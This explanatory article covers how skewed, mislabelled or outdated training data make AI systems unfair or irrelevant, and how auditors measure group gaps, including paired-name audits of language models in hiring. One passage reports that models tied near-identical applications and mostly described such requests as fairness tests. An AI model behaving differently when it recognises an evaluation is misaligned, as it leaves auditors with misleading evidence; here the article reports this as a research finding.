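# Data dependence and bias in AI systems: how skewed or outdated training data produce unfair or irrelevant results, and how developers find the fault

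## How training data shape what a model does, and how the data can be wrong

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to do a task from examples, called training data. Older software instead follows rules that a programmer wrote. Banks use machine learning to score loan applicants, employers use it to sort job applications, and the language models behind chatbots are built with it too. In the simplest case, each training example pairs recorded facts about a case, called features, with a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. For a past borrower, the features might be income, occupation and debts, and the label might be whether the borrower repaid the loan. The finished model then makes predictions about new people, called the deployment population.

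A model learns its behaviour from examples, so faults in the examples can become faults in its results. The results may be unfair, with one group of people suffering more errors or getting fewer loans or interviews for no good reason. They may also be irrelevant, meaning that they do not fit the case at hand or the world as it is now. Different faults can produce similar results, so a developer who guesses wrong about the cause will make the wrong repair.

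Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, use two imaginary colleagues to show that collecting more data corrects some faults but not others. One builds a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. Suspecting that the records include too few women who had heart attacks, the colleague collects more, and the model improves. The other builds a model to rate job candidates from their résumés, using human assessors' ratings as labels. This model also disfavours women, but collecting more women's records doesn't help, because the fault is in the assessors' ratings and the new records are labelled in the same way.

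### How training works

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. A simple loan score might multiply income by one number and debts by another and add the results; a large language model has billions of such numbers. During training, a program computes the model's answer for an example, compares it with the label, and turns the discrepancy into a penalty, the loss. The loss may be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the square of the difference where the answer is a score. The program then shifts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss over the examples, and repeats this until the average stops falling. For n examples with features x and labels y, it is looking for the function f that makes

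(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

as small as possible. The first training stage of a language model fits the same description: the features are the text so far, and the label is the next word or piece of a word.

Every example has the same weight in that average, so a group counts in proportion to the number of examples it supplies. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 examples come from group A and 50 from group B, and that the model can learn only two rules. The first rule errs on 5% of group A and 40% of group B, and the second on 8% of A and 10% of B. The first makes 67.5 errors per thousand examples and the second makes 81, so training selects the first, which leaves group B with an error rate of 40%. If each group had supplied 500 examples, the first rule would have made 225 errors and the second 90, so training would have selected the second.

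A more flexible model can avoid this trade-off by learning a separate rule for each group, but it often has too few examples of the rare group to do so. Suresh and Guttag (2019) observed in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a model will probably be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even when the sample mirrors the population perfectly.

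If a model is trained to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the labels, the best possible score for any combination of features is the average label of the cases that share it, a standard result set out in the textbook chapter *Classification*. Biased labels therefore make even the best possible model biased. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case: Mary and John can both repay a loan, but Mary lives in a poor neighbourhood, where prejudiced lenders refuse one in ten creditworthy applicants. In the resulting records, people like John always get the loan and people like Mary get it 90% of the time. A model that fits the records well will reproduce this gap. Because lenders decide by cut-offs, even a gap this small can change a decision: an applicant from Mary's neighbourhood whose true chance of repaying is 55% would score 49.5%,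 below a 50% cut-off. More records from the same lenders would only make the model reproduce the gap more precisely.

In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law that "the computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." Training reduces the average error over those examples, and that average doesn't measure whether a label was fair when it was recorded or whether it still holds. A record from twenty years ago has the same weight as one from last week unless a developer weights them differently.

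### Four faults

A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the deployment population. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a general-purpose collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States and only 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that models trained on it did markedly worse on Indian and Pakistani pictures of subjects such as bridegrooms. The shortage can come from how people gather data, as when medical records cover only the patients whom someone thought ill enough to screen. It can also result from earlier discrimination, since an employer who seldom hired from a group has few records of how that group's members perform.

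A shortage of data about one group does more harm when the groups differ in the pattern the model has to learn. Barocas and Selbst worry most about such cases. In their example, the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones who do, so the model learns to value the younger ones' credentials. Where the same traits predict success in both groups, the model can learn about the small group from the large one. That may help explain why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) found underrepresentation much less harmful than the next fault.

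Label bias means that labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. The hiring assessors' ratings are an example. Label bias can occur without prejudice. If a company watches workers at one factory more closely than those at another, it will record more mistakes at the first even when the work is equally good. A common source of label bias is the proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes the best-known case, a widely used algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs. It used the cost of care to measure need, and as a result fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

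A spurious signal is an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task. In another of Baumann's cases, automated video-interview software gave different personality assessments depending on a candidate's glasses or the background of the room. Any pattern that lowers the average loss is useful in training, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Developers normally test a model on data set aside from the same collection, which contain the same spurious signal, so the test score looks good.

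The last fault is that data go out of date. In Suresh and Guttag's example, data that describe Boston thirty years ago will probably not describe its people today. Predictive models become less accurate through drift, a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the right answer. Language models have a training cutoff, a date after which their training data contain little or nothing, so a model with a June cutoff cannot know from training who won an election that November.

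Underrepresentation and label bias tend to produce unfair results, because both are differences between groups. Spurious signals and old data tend to produce irrelevant results, and may do so for everyone. But one fault can do both. If interview software marks people down for glasses, the score is irrelevant to the job, and it is also unfair to older candidates, who wear glasses more often. An image classifier that learned mostly from American photographs is not much use to someone in Lahore. Old text can be out of date in both its facts and its attitudes. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from large amounts of text to represent the meanings of words. The study found that embeddings from a given decade's text carried that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities.

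### Two measures of the gap between groups

To say how unfair a set of decisions is, an auditor needs a number, and the literature offers many. Two of them recur throughout the subject. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the positive decision. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in the share of true positives that the model finds; in lending, these are the applicants who would repay and whom the model approves, as a share of all who would repay. Take a lender whose model has judged 100 applicants from each of two groups:

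| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Would repay, and model approves | 45 | 24 |
| Would not repay, but model approves | 5 | 6 |
| All approvals | 50 | 30 |

The model approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so the demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. Of the applicants who would repay, it approves 45 out of 50 in group A (90%) and 24 out of 40 in group B (60%), so the equal opportunity gap is 30 points.

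Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. A perfect model would approve exactly the 50 and the 40 who would repay, which closes the equal opportunity gap but leaves a demographic parity gap of 10 points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which proposed the equal opportunity measure, gave as a main argument for it that requiring equal approval rates rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the groups differ in the outcome. If the lender instead added 20 people from group B who will not repay to its original approvals, both groups would have 50 approvals and the demographic parity gap would be zero, but 16 creditworthy people in group B would still have no loan. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) contains several examples in which the proportions are equal but individuals are treated plainly unfairly.

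An auditor can measure the demographic parity gap without knowing which loan applicants would have repaid, but needs that information to measure the equal opportunity gap. If the information comes from biased labels, the measurement of the equal opportunity gap will also be biased.

### Why deleting the protected attribute seldom helps

Fairness through unawareness means removing a protected attribute, such as race or sex, from the data so that the model cannot use it. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) finds this approach generally insufficient because some of the remaining features are proxy features, from which group membership can be guessed. It gives geographic location as an example.

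Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges. Deleting the column for sex from the training data leaves those rejections in the labels. A model that marks down those colleges will match the labels better than one that does not, so training moves the parameters toward marking them down, which lowers the loss even without the deleted column.

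A model can infer a person's group from many features even if each is only a weak clue. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of n features, and the features are independent and normally distributed. The best guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.05 × √n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 52% with one feature, 69% with 100, and 94% with 1,000. *Classification* gives browsing history as an example, since visits to a given website may be very slightly more common among women or among men. According to the chapter, with enough such features, a model without the protected attribute computes essentially the same function as a model that has it.

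That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. Real features overlap, so the hundredth may add nothing to the first ninety-nine. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the claim on the records of about 5.2 million American patients. They first predicted each patient's race from name and address, then added over 1,000 further features, including insurance plans, allergies, vital signs and diagnoses. The additions helped very little, and the predictions remained noisy.

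Other data reveal much more. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which models recognised patients' race from X-rays with AUC scores between 0.91 and 0.99. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another study they cite, models distinguished Black from white patients using their clinical notes with a score of up to 0.83, while more than 40 physicians reading the same notes could not. Intuition is a poor guide to which features predict race. In mortgage data from Boston, for example, ordinary credit information predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

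So a developer has to measure how much the remaining features reveal about the protected attribute, and can do this by training a second model to predict it from them. When Ceccon and colleagues did this for several standard datasets, the AUC was 0.93 for sex in an income dataset but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. They also found that label bias did more damage where proxy features were strong.

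Removing the proxy features as well also removes the legitimate information that many of them carry. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. It dropped the feature, knowing that where people live in American cities is closely correlated with race. According to Barocas and Selbst, other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious point at which a feature becomes too closely correlated with a group to use, or relevant enough to keep despite the correlation.

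Lack of information about a group can also cause errors. In an example from *Fairness Through Awareness*, an organisation looking for the most talented people selects for economics without knowing a minority's culture, and therefore picks the wrong members of that minority. The same problem arises in medicine, where men and women with the same condition may show different symptoms. An auditor who has no record of the protected attribute also cannot compute either of the two gaps directly.

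### Earlier lists of causes, and causes outside the data

The idea that software can discriminate without anyone intending it predates today's systems. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), whose role in this history is described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), divided bias in computer systems into bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges in use. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) applied the argument about data to American discrimination law. Suresh and Guttag later listed seven sources of harm across a system's whole life.

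Several of the seven have little to do with faulty examples. A developer may fit one model to groups that need different ones, or test it on a benchmark that leaves out some of its users. A court may set the length of a sentence using a score designed to predict reoffending. Technical choices during training also matter. Pruning, which deletes parameters to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, can widen the accuracy gap between common and rare kinds of case, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about the most frequent features. Training methods that protect the privacy of people in the data limit how much unusual examples can influence the model, which lowers accuracy on underrepresented groups. After learning from text, language models are trained further on sample answers and on ratings of their own answers. The preferences of the people who write and rate those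 answers can bias the model even if the original text was sound.

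## Measuring whether a system treats groups unequally

An auditor who suspects a fault in the data first measures the system's results for each group. This shows whether there is a gap to explain and provides a baseline for judging any later repair. The auditor chooses which groups to compare and which harm to measure, runs the system on cases with known answers, computes each group's results and their uncertainty, and then decides whether any gap calls for action.

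The choice of measure depends on the harm that an error could cause. In cancer screening, the worst error is usually a missed cancer, so the auditor compares the detection rate, the share of cancers that the model finds, across groups. The difference is called the equal opportunity gap. In a search for benefit fraud, the people at risk are honest claimants, so the auditor compares the false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the model flags. An employer seldom learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it may be able to compare only selection rates.

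Comparing broad groups can hide harm to a narrower group within them. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a GPT model rated about 361,000 résumés, women received higher scores but Black men received lower ones. An auditor who compared only Black and white applicants would have averaged Black men's scores with Black women's. But narrower groups contain fewer people, so figures about them are less certain.

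### How uncertain a small group's results are

Suppose that the test data contain 100 patients from a minority who have the disease, and that the model finds 80 of them. The detection rate is 80%, but another 100 patients would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For a rate p measured on n cases, the simplest formula is

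p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 80% ± 7.8 points here, or 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, a more reliable formula for small samples, gives 71% to 87%.

Now suppose that the majority group includes 1,000 patients with the disease and that the model finds 870 of them. The gap is 7 points. The interval on the gap combines the uncertainty of both rates and runs from about −1 to 15 points. The data are therefore compatible with no gap or a very serious one, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the model is fair.

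Only patients who have the disease count towards a detection rate, and halving the width of the rate's confidence interval takes four times as many of them. If 5% of the minority group have the disease, finding 100 such patients means testing 2,000 people from that group, and finding 400 means testing 8,000. Underrepresentation therefore leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from and the auditor with fewer cases to measure.

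The decision also needs a threshold. Under the four-fifths rule in American guidelines on employee selection, a group's selection rate is grounds for suspicion if it is below 80% of the best-treated group's rate. The lender in the earlier example approved 30% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.6, so an employer with those figures would fall below the threshold.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) builds the rule into an automated audit that marks each result as pass, investigate or fail. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Their example applies nine measures to ten versions of a set of invented résumés, giving 90 results. At the usual 5% significance level, four or five of these would be false alarms even if the system treated everyone alike, so the researchers correct for multiple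 tests. Most of the results were within tolerance, but two measures of ranking gave borderline findings. One of these findings came from the neutral résumés, which had no added signs of group membership, so such signs can't have caused it.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

A risk score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. For example, about 30% of the people who score 30% turn out to be positive, whichever group they belong to. In general, no score can have both calibration and equal error rates across groups when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are truly positive.

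Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The core of the argument is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its true positives and y the average score of its true negatives. In a calibrated system the group's average score equals its base rate, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

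If two groups have different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them. The left-hand side must then differ too, so x and y cannot both be the same in the two groups. The exception is a perfect score, with x = 1 and y = 0, for which the division is undefined and the first equation holds at any base rate.

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* that yes-or-no predictions have the same problem. Take a model that flags people in two groups:

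| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged by the model | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |

In both groups, 80% of the model's flags are correct, and the model flags 80% of the actual positives. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 actual negatives in group A (20%) and only 40 of the 800 in group B (5%). Equalising the false positive rates would make one of the other two rates unequal.

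Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were much more likely than white people to have received a high score. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Recorded reoffending rates differed between them, so both statements could be true.

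When groups have different base rates, a model can't pass every fairness test at once, so an auditor should choose a measure before seeing the numbers, based on the harm it captures. This result doesn't excuse every gap. A model's gaps may be larger than the difference in base rates makes unavoidable, for instance because it learned from too few examples of one group. When base rates are close, the unavoidable conflict is small. The difference in base rates may itself come from biased labels.

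### Paired audits

When two groups of real applicants get different results, their applications usually differ too, so it is hard to separate the effect of group membership from that of experience or schooling. A paired audit avoids this problem by comparing the system's decisions on two applications that are identical except for the name, for example, a name common among white Americans on one and a name common among Black Americans on the other. The auditor does not need to know the right decision, because it is the same for both applications.

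Economists developed the method to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Keita and colleagues put the resulting gap at 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names; after adjustment for employer and occupation, it is 1.6 points.

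A paired audit by name measures only the effect of the name. A model that marks down graduates of women's colleges would still pass, because it would treat two graduates of the same women's college alike. Comparing results for real applicants would expose that fault, which is a reason to use both methods.

### Fourteen language models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 language models from eight developers, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level American jobs, which gave 24,024 complete pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model, in the role of a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to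 offering a telephone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women.

In the table, a positive gap favours white or male names and a negative one favours Black or female names. The third column gives the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a "yes", then the number in which only the Black-named applicant did.

| Model | White minus Black, in points (95% interval) | Only white / only Black | Men minus women, in points |
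|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 (+1.82 to +2.43) | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (−0.48 to +0.21) | 871 / 904 | +0.11 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 (−0.61 to +0.27) | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (−0.40 to +0.07) | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (−0.73 to +0.02) | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (−0.73 to −0.01) | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 |
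| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 (−0.75 to −0.07) | 786 / 881 | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 (−0.94 to −0.44) | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |
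| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model and the only one from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names or men. Nine of them favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

The significance test for such data, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo had 953 + 443 = 1,396 of these, or 5.8% of all pairs. If the name made no systematic difference, each should be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b pairs going one way and c the other, the test statistic is

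(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

If there were no real difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 185.6 is very strong evidence of one. For GPT-5.4-mini, with 871 and 904 pairs, the same formula gives about 0.6. The test treats all pairs as independent, but four pairs share each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also computed the intervals in the table by repeatedly redrawing whole advertisements at random, and their main conclusions did not change.

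Even very strong evidence that a gap exists does not show that the gap is large. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of applicants, and the success rate for Black names was about 98% of the rate for white names, well above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. The same result looks worse when measured by rejections, because the model rejected roughly 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of white-named ones.

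Names can affect individual applicants even when the gap between groups is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences went almost equally in both directions and cancelled out. Some of these differences may be noise, since language models can answer an identical request differently even at their most predictable setting. An auditor can find out how many by sending the same application twice.

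### The same gap can have several causes

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for white names in its training text. In newer models, they suggest, developers' later training on sample answers and ratings first reversed this preference and then moved the models towards neutrality. This explanation would fit the tendency of models that favour Black names to favour women too, but Gao and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would run the same audit on one model before and after the later training.

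Other explanations are possible, because the newer models also learned from different text and differ in size. Of the two Llama models, the smaller had the largest gap in favour of Black names, and the larger had no significant race gap. The comparison also includes only one older model, which is weak evidence for a claim about a whole generation.

The audit measures how much names changed the decisions, but it can't identify whether the training text caused the gap or raters' preferences overcorrected for that text. If the text is at fault, a developer might change it, but if the preferences overcorrected, more balanced text could leave the gap in place or even widen it.

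### Audits that disagree

Other audits of language models in hiring have produced mixed results. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.20. Telling the models to ignore gender did not meaningfully change the overall result, but deleting the names removed nearly all of the effect. Deleting names is almost certain to do this in a paired audit, because the two résumés are then identical. Real applicants' résumés may still reveal their group through hobbies or languages.

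Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1% and 2.8%. One of the five models, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women when Gao and colleagues asked it for interview decisions.

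The two audits differed in the outputs they requested and in how they signalled gender. Keita and colleagues changed the wording as well as the name, title and pronouns, so that a woman might be "understanding" and a man "technical". When they varied these separately in four of the models, male-style wording raised the salary every time. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one in the expert's role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Part of the male advantage therefore came from adjectives that the researchers had added.

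The choice of cue for a group also matters outside hiring. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports results from Tonneau and colleagues, who compared different cues for the same group over 14.8 million prompts. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the style of language in a job advertisement can also trigger bias.

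In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question could explain such disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find the same reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction.

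Vohra and Ravikiran's side-by-side rankings show how an audit can mislead. When four applications were identical except for names signalling different races, the models ranked them as tied every time. But the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and when asked the purpose of such a request, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Ties between nearly identical applications are therefore weak evidence of how a model would rank real candidates, so the researchers also built sets in which the applications differed in quality, and rotated the names among them.

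In those sets, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, which was at least comparable to any difference between races. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger order effect in the opposite direction. The four models they tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the models usually chose the weaker one when the stronger came first. The researchers found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and other Indian surnames. An auditor cannot assume which position a model will favour, so they have to show each set of candidates in every order or shuffle them.

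In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, changing the wording of the instructions shifted the difference between races by only 0.01 rating points when they compared names on the same applications. Their first comparison had shown a shift of 0.32 points, which seemed to reverse the difference, because Black names happened to be on weaker applications in the sample used for the new wording. Vohra and Ravikiran tried only two rewordings, and only in hiring, so this is weak evidence that wording never matters. Keita and colleagues cite an audit in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt.

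To test whether their method could detect bias, Vohra and Ravikiran also planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted difference of 0.5 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.1 or less. Without such a test, a finding of no bias may only mean that the audit was not sensitive enough to detect it.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing claims of this kind against Workday, which sells hiring software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. He and other plaintiffs allege that its AI tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. They also allege that Workday trains the tools on data about employers' existing workforces, which the company disputes, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a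 Reuters report. Workday told Reuters that the claims are false and that its technology evaluates only qualifications, in a report reprinted by Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The court has not decided whether the tools discriminate. The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to proceed as a class action, and Workday opposed the request on November 10; the hearing is due on March 9, 2027. In filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case do not record it.

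## Checking who is missing from the data

A model may make more errors for one group than another because its training data contain too few examples of that group. To check this, a developer can first compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the deployment population, then count the positive cases in each group and each combination of groups. Finally, the developer can retrain the model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error against the number of examples.

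In the first step, developers have to compare the data with the people the system will be used on. A national census is the wrong comparison for a heart clinic, because its patients are older than the general population.

A group's share of the data can look tolerable while the number of useful examples is tiny. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients made up 3.4% of them, or about 880 people, and 10.3% of those, about 90, died. The researchers trained the model on half the data and tested it on a quarter, which left about 45 of these deaths for training and about 23 for testing. A detection rate of 50% measured on 23 deaths has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in either direction. Combinations of groups can have even fewer cases. For example,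 a dataset can be half women and a fifth Black and contain hardly any Black women.

### When a small share does harm

Suppose that an illness begins above a marker value of 10 in group A and above 8 in group B, and that values in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The data hold 950 people from A and 50 from B. The model is a single cut-off, c, above which it predicts illness. If c lies between 8 and 10, the model gives false alarms to people in A with values between c and 10, and misses ill people in B with values between 8 and c. The expected number of errors is

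950 × (10 − c)/20 + 50 × (c − 8)/20

which falls from 95 at a cut-off of 8 to 5 at a cut-off of 10. Training therefore selects 10. That misclassifies nobody in A and 10% of B. Since 60% of group B are ill, the model misses one in six of its ill members.

With 500 people from each group, the expression becomes 25 × (10 − c) + 25 × (c − 8), which equals 50 for any c. Every cut-off from 8 to 10 is now equally good by the measure used in training, so the choice between them will depend on chance variation in the sample. A cut-off of 10 still misses one in six ill people in B. A cut-off of 8 finds them all, but gives false alarms to a fifth of the healthy people in A. Balancing the data stops training from favouring A but doesn't fix the model, because the two groups need different cut-offs and the model has only one. Giving each person in B nineteen times the weight would lead to the same tie.

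A model with a separate cut-off for each group can classify everyone correctly, but it needs enough examples from each group to place the cut-offs accurately. If training puts each cut-off midway between the highest healthy value and the lowest ill value in the group's data, the model will misclassify on average about 1/(2n) of a group with n examples. That is 5% with 10 examples, 1% with 50 and 0.1% with 500.

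A group's small share of the training data does harm in two situations: when the groups differ and the model can't fit both, and when the model could fit both but has too few examples of the smaller group.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues turned this distinction into a general method by splitting each group's error into three parts. Bias is the difference between the model's typical prediction, averaged over many possible training sets, and the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that comes from using one particular training set. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features.

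| Part of the error | In the cut-off example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | One cut-off for two groups that need different ones | A more flexible model |
| Variance | A cut-off for B that rests on 50 people | More examples from B |
| Noise | People with the same marker value, some ill and some well | A new measurement |

"Bias" is a statistical term here and does not mean prejudice. The vocabulary can be confusing because, according to *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), fairness researchers commonly use "label bias" for noise that differs between groups.

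The gap between two groups is then the sum of three differences:

gap = |(noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B)|

These can cancel out, so a small gap may hide two large faults. Chen and colleagues also proved that if the noise differs between groups, a model can close the gap only with new information or by making its predictions worse than necessary. Many standard fairness corrections worsen predictions this way. In a hospital, that would mean deliberately misjudging some patients, so Chen and colleagues recommend looking at the data first.

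More data from the same source reduce only the variance. To find out how much of a gap is variance, a developer can fit a learning curve for each group:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the error, from bias and noise, that would remain with unlimited data. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the first term. Developers have reason to collect more of a group's data if the curve for that group is still falling, and to change the model or the features if it is flat.

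Chen and colleagues fitted such curves to census records, using a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They repeated each measurement 50 times on different random samples. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and this gap shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. In the main run, it missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women, a gap of 6 points, though the figure for women was itself uncertain by more than 6 points. The false positive rate was about 8 points higher for men. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the curves give gaps of about 4 and 8 points. On those estimates, more records of the same kind would remove perhaps a third of the first gap and none of the second.

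The remaining error looked largely like noise, and it was uneven across groups. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case dividing managerial jobs into finer categories would help more than adding people to the data.

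In the hospital data, group size was a poor guide to error rate. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate although they made up 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. Black patients had a very different error rate from Hispanic patients, although nearly the same proportion of each group died. Some of the gaps narrowed with more data. The researchers also grouped the notes by topic and found that error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which shows a developer where to look much better than an overall average does. In a third dataset, of book reviews, predictions of the rating were less accurate for books by women than for books by men, and the curves suggested that more reviews for the less represented gender could close the gap entirely.

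In preliminary work, Chen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for bias, training a separate model for each group. Errors rose in both groups because each model was trained on fewer people and could no longer learn from the other group's data.

Their method takes the labels as correct, so a falling curve is no evidence that the labels are sound.

### Faces

Missing data became a public issue through face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two collections of faces that researchers commonly used as benchmarks. A company that tested its product on such a collection could report high accuracy without noticing the errors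 on darker-skinned women.

Official tests also found gaps in face recognition, a different task that involves matching two photographs of the same person. Using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, NIST, the American standards institute, reported in 2019 that accuracy varied widely by age, sex and race or country of birth. Gaps between groups persisted in NIST's latest results (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

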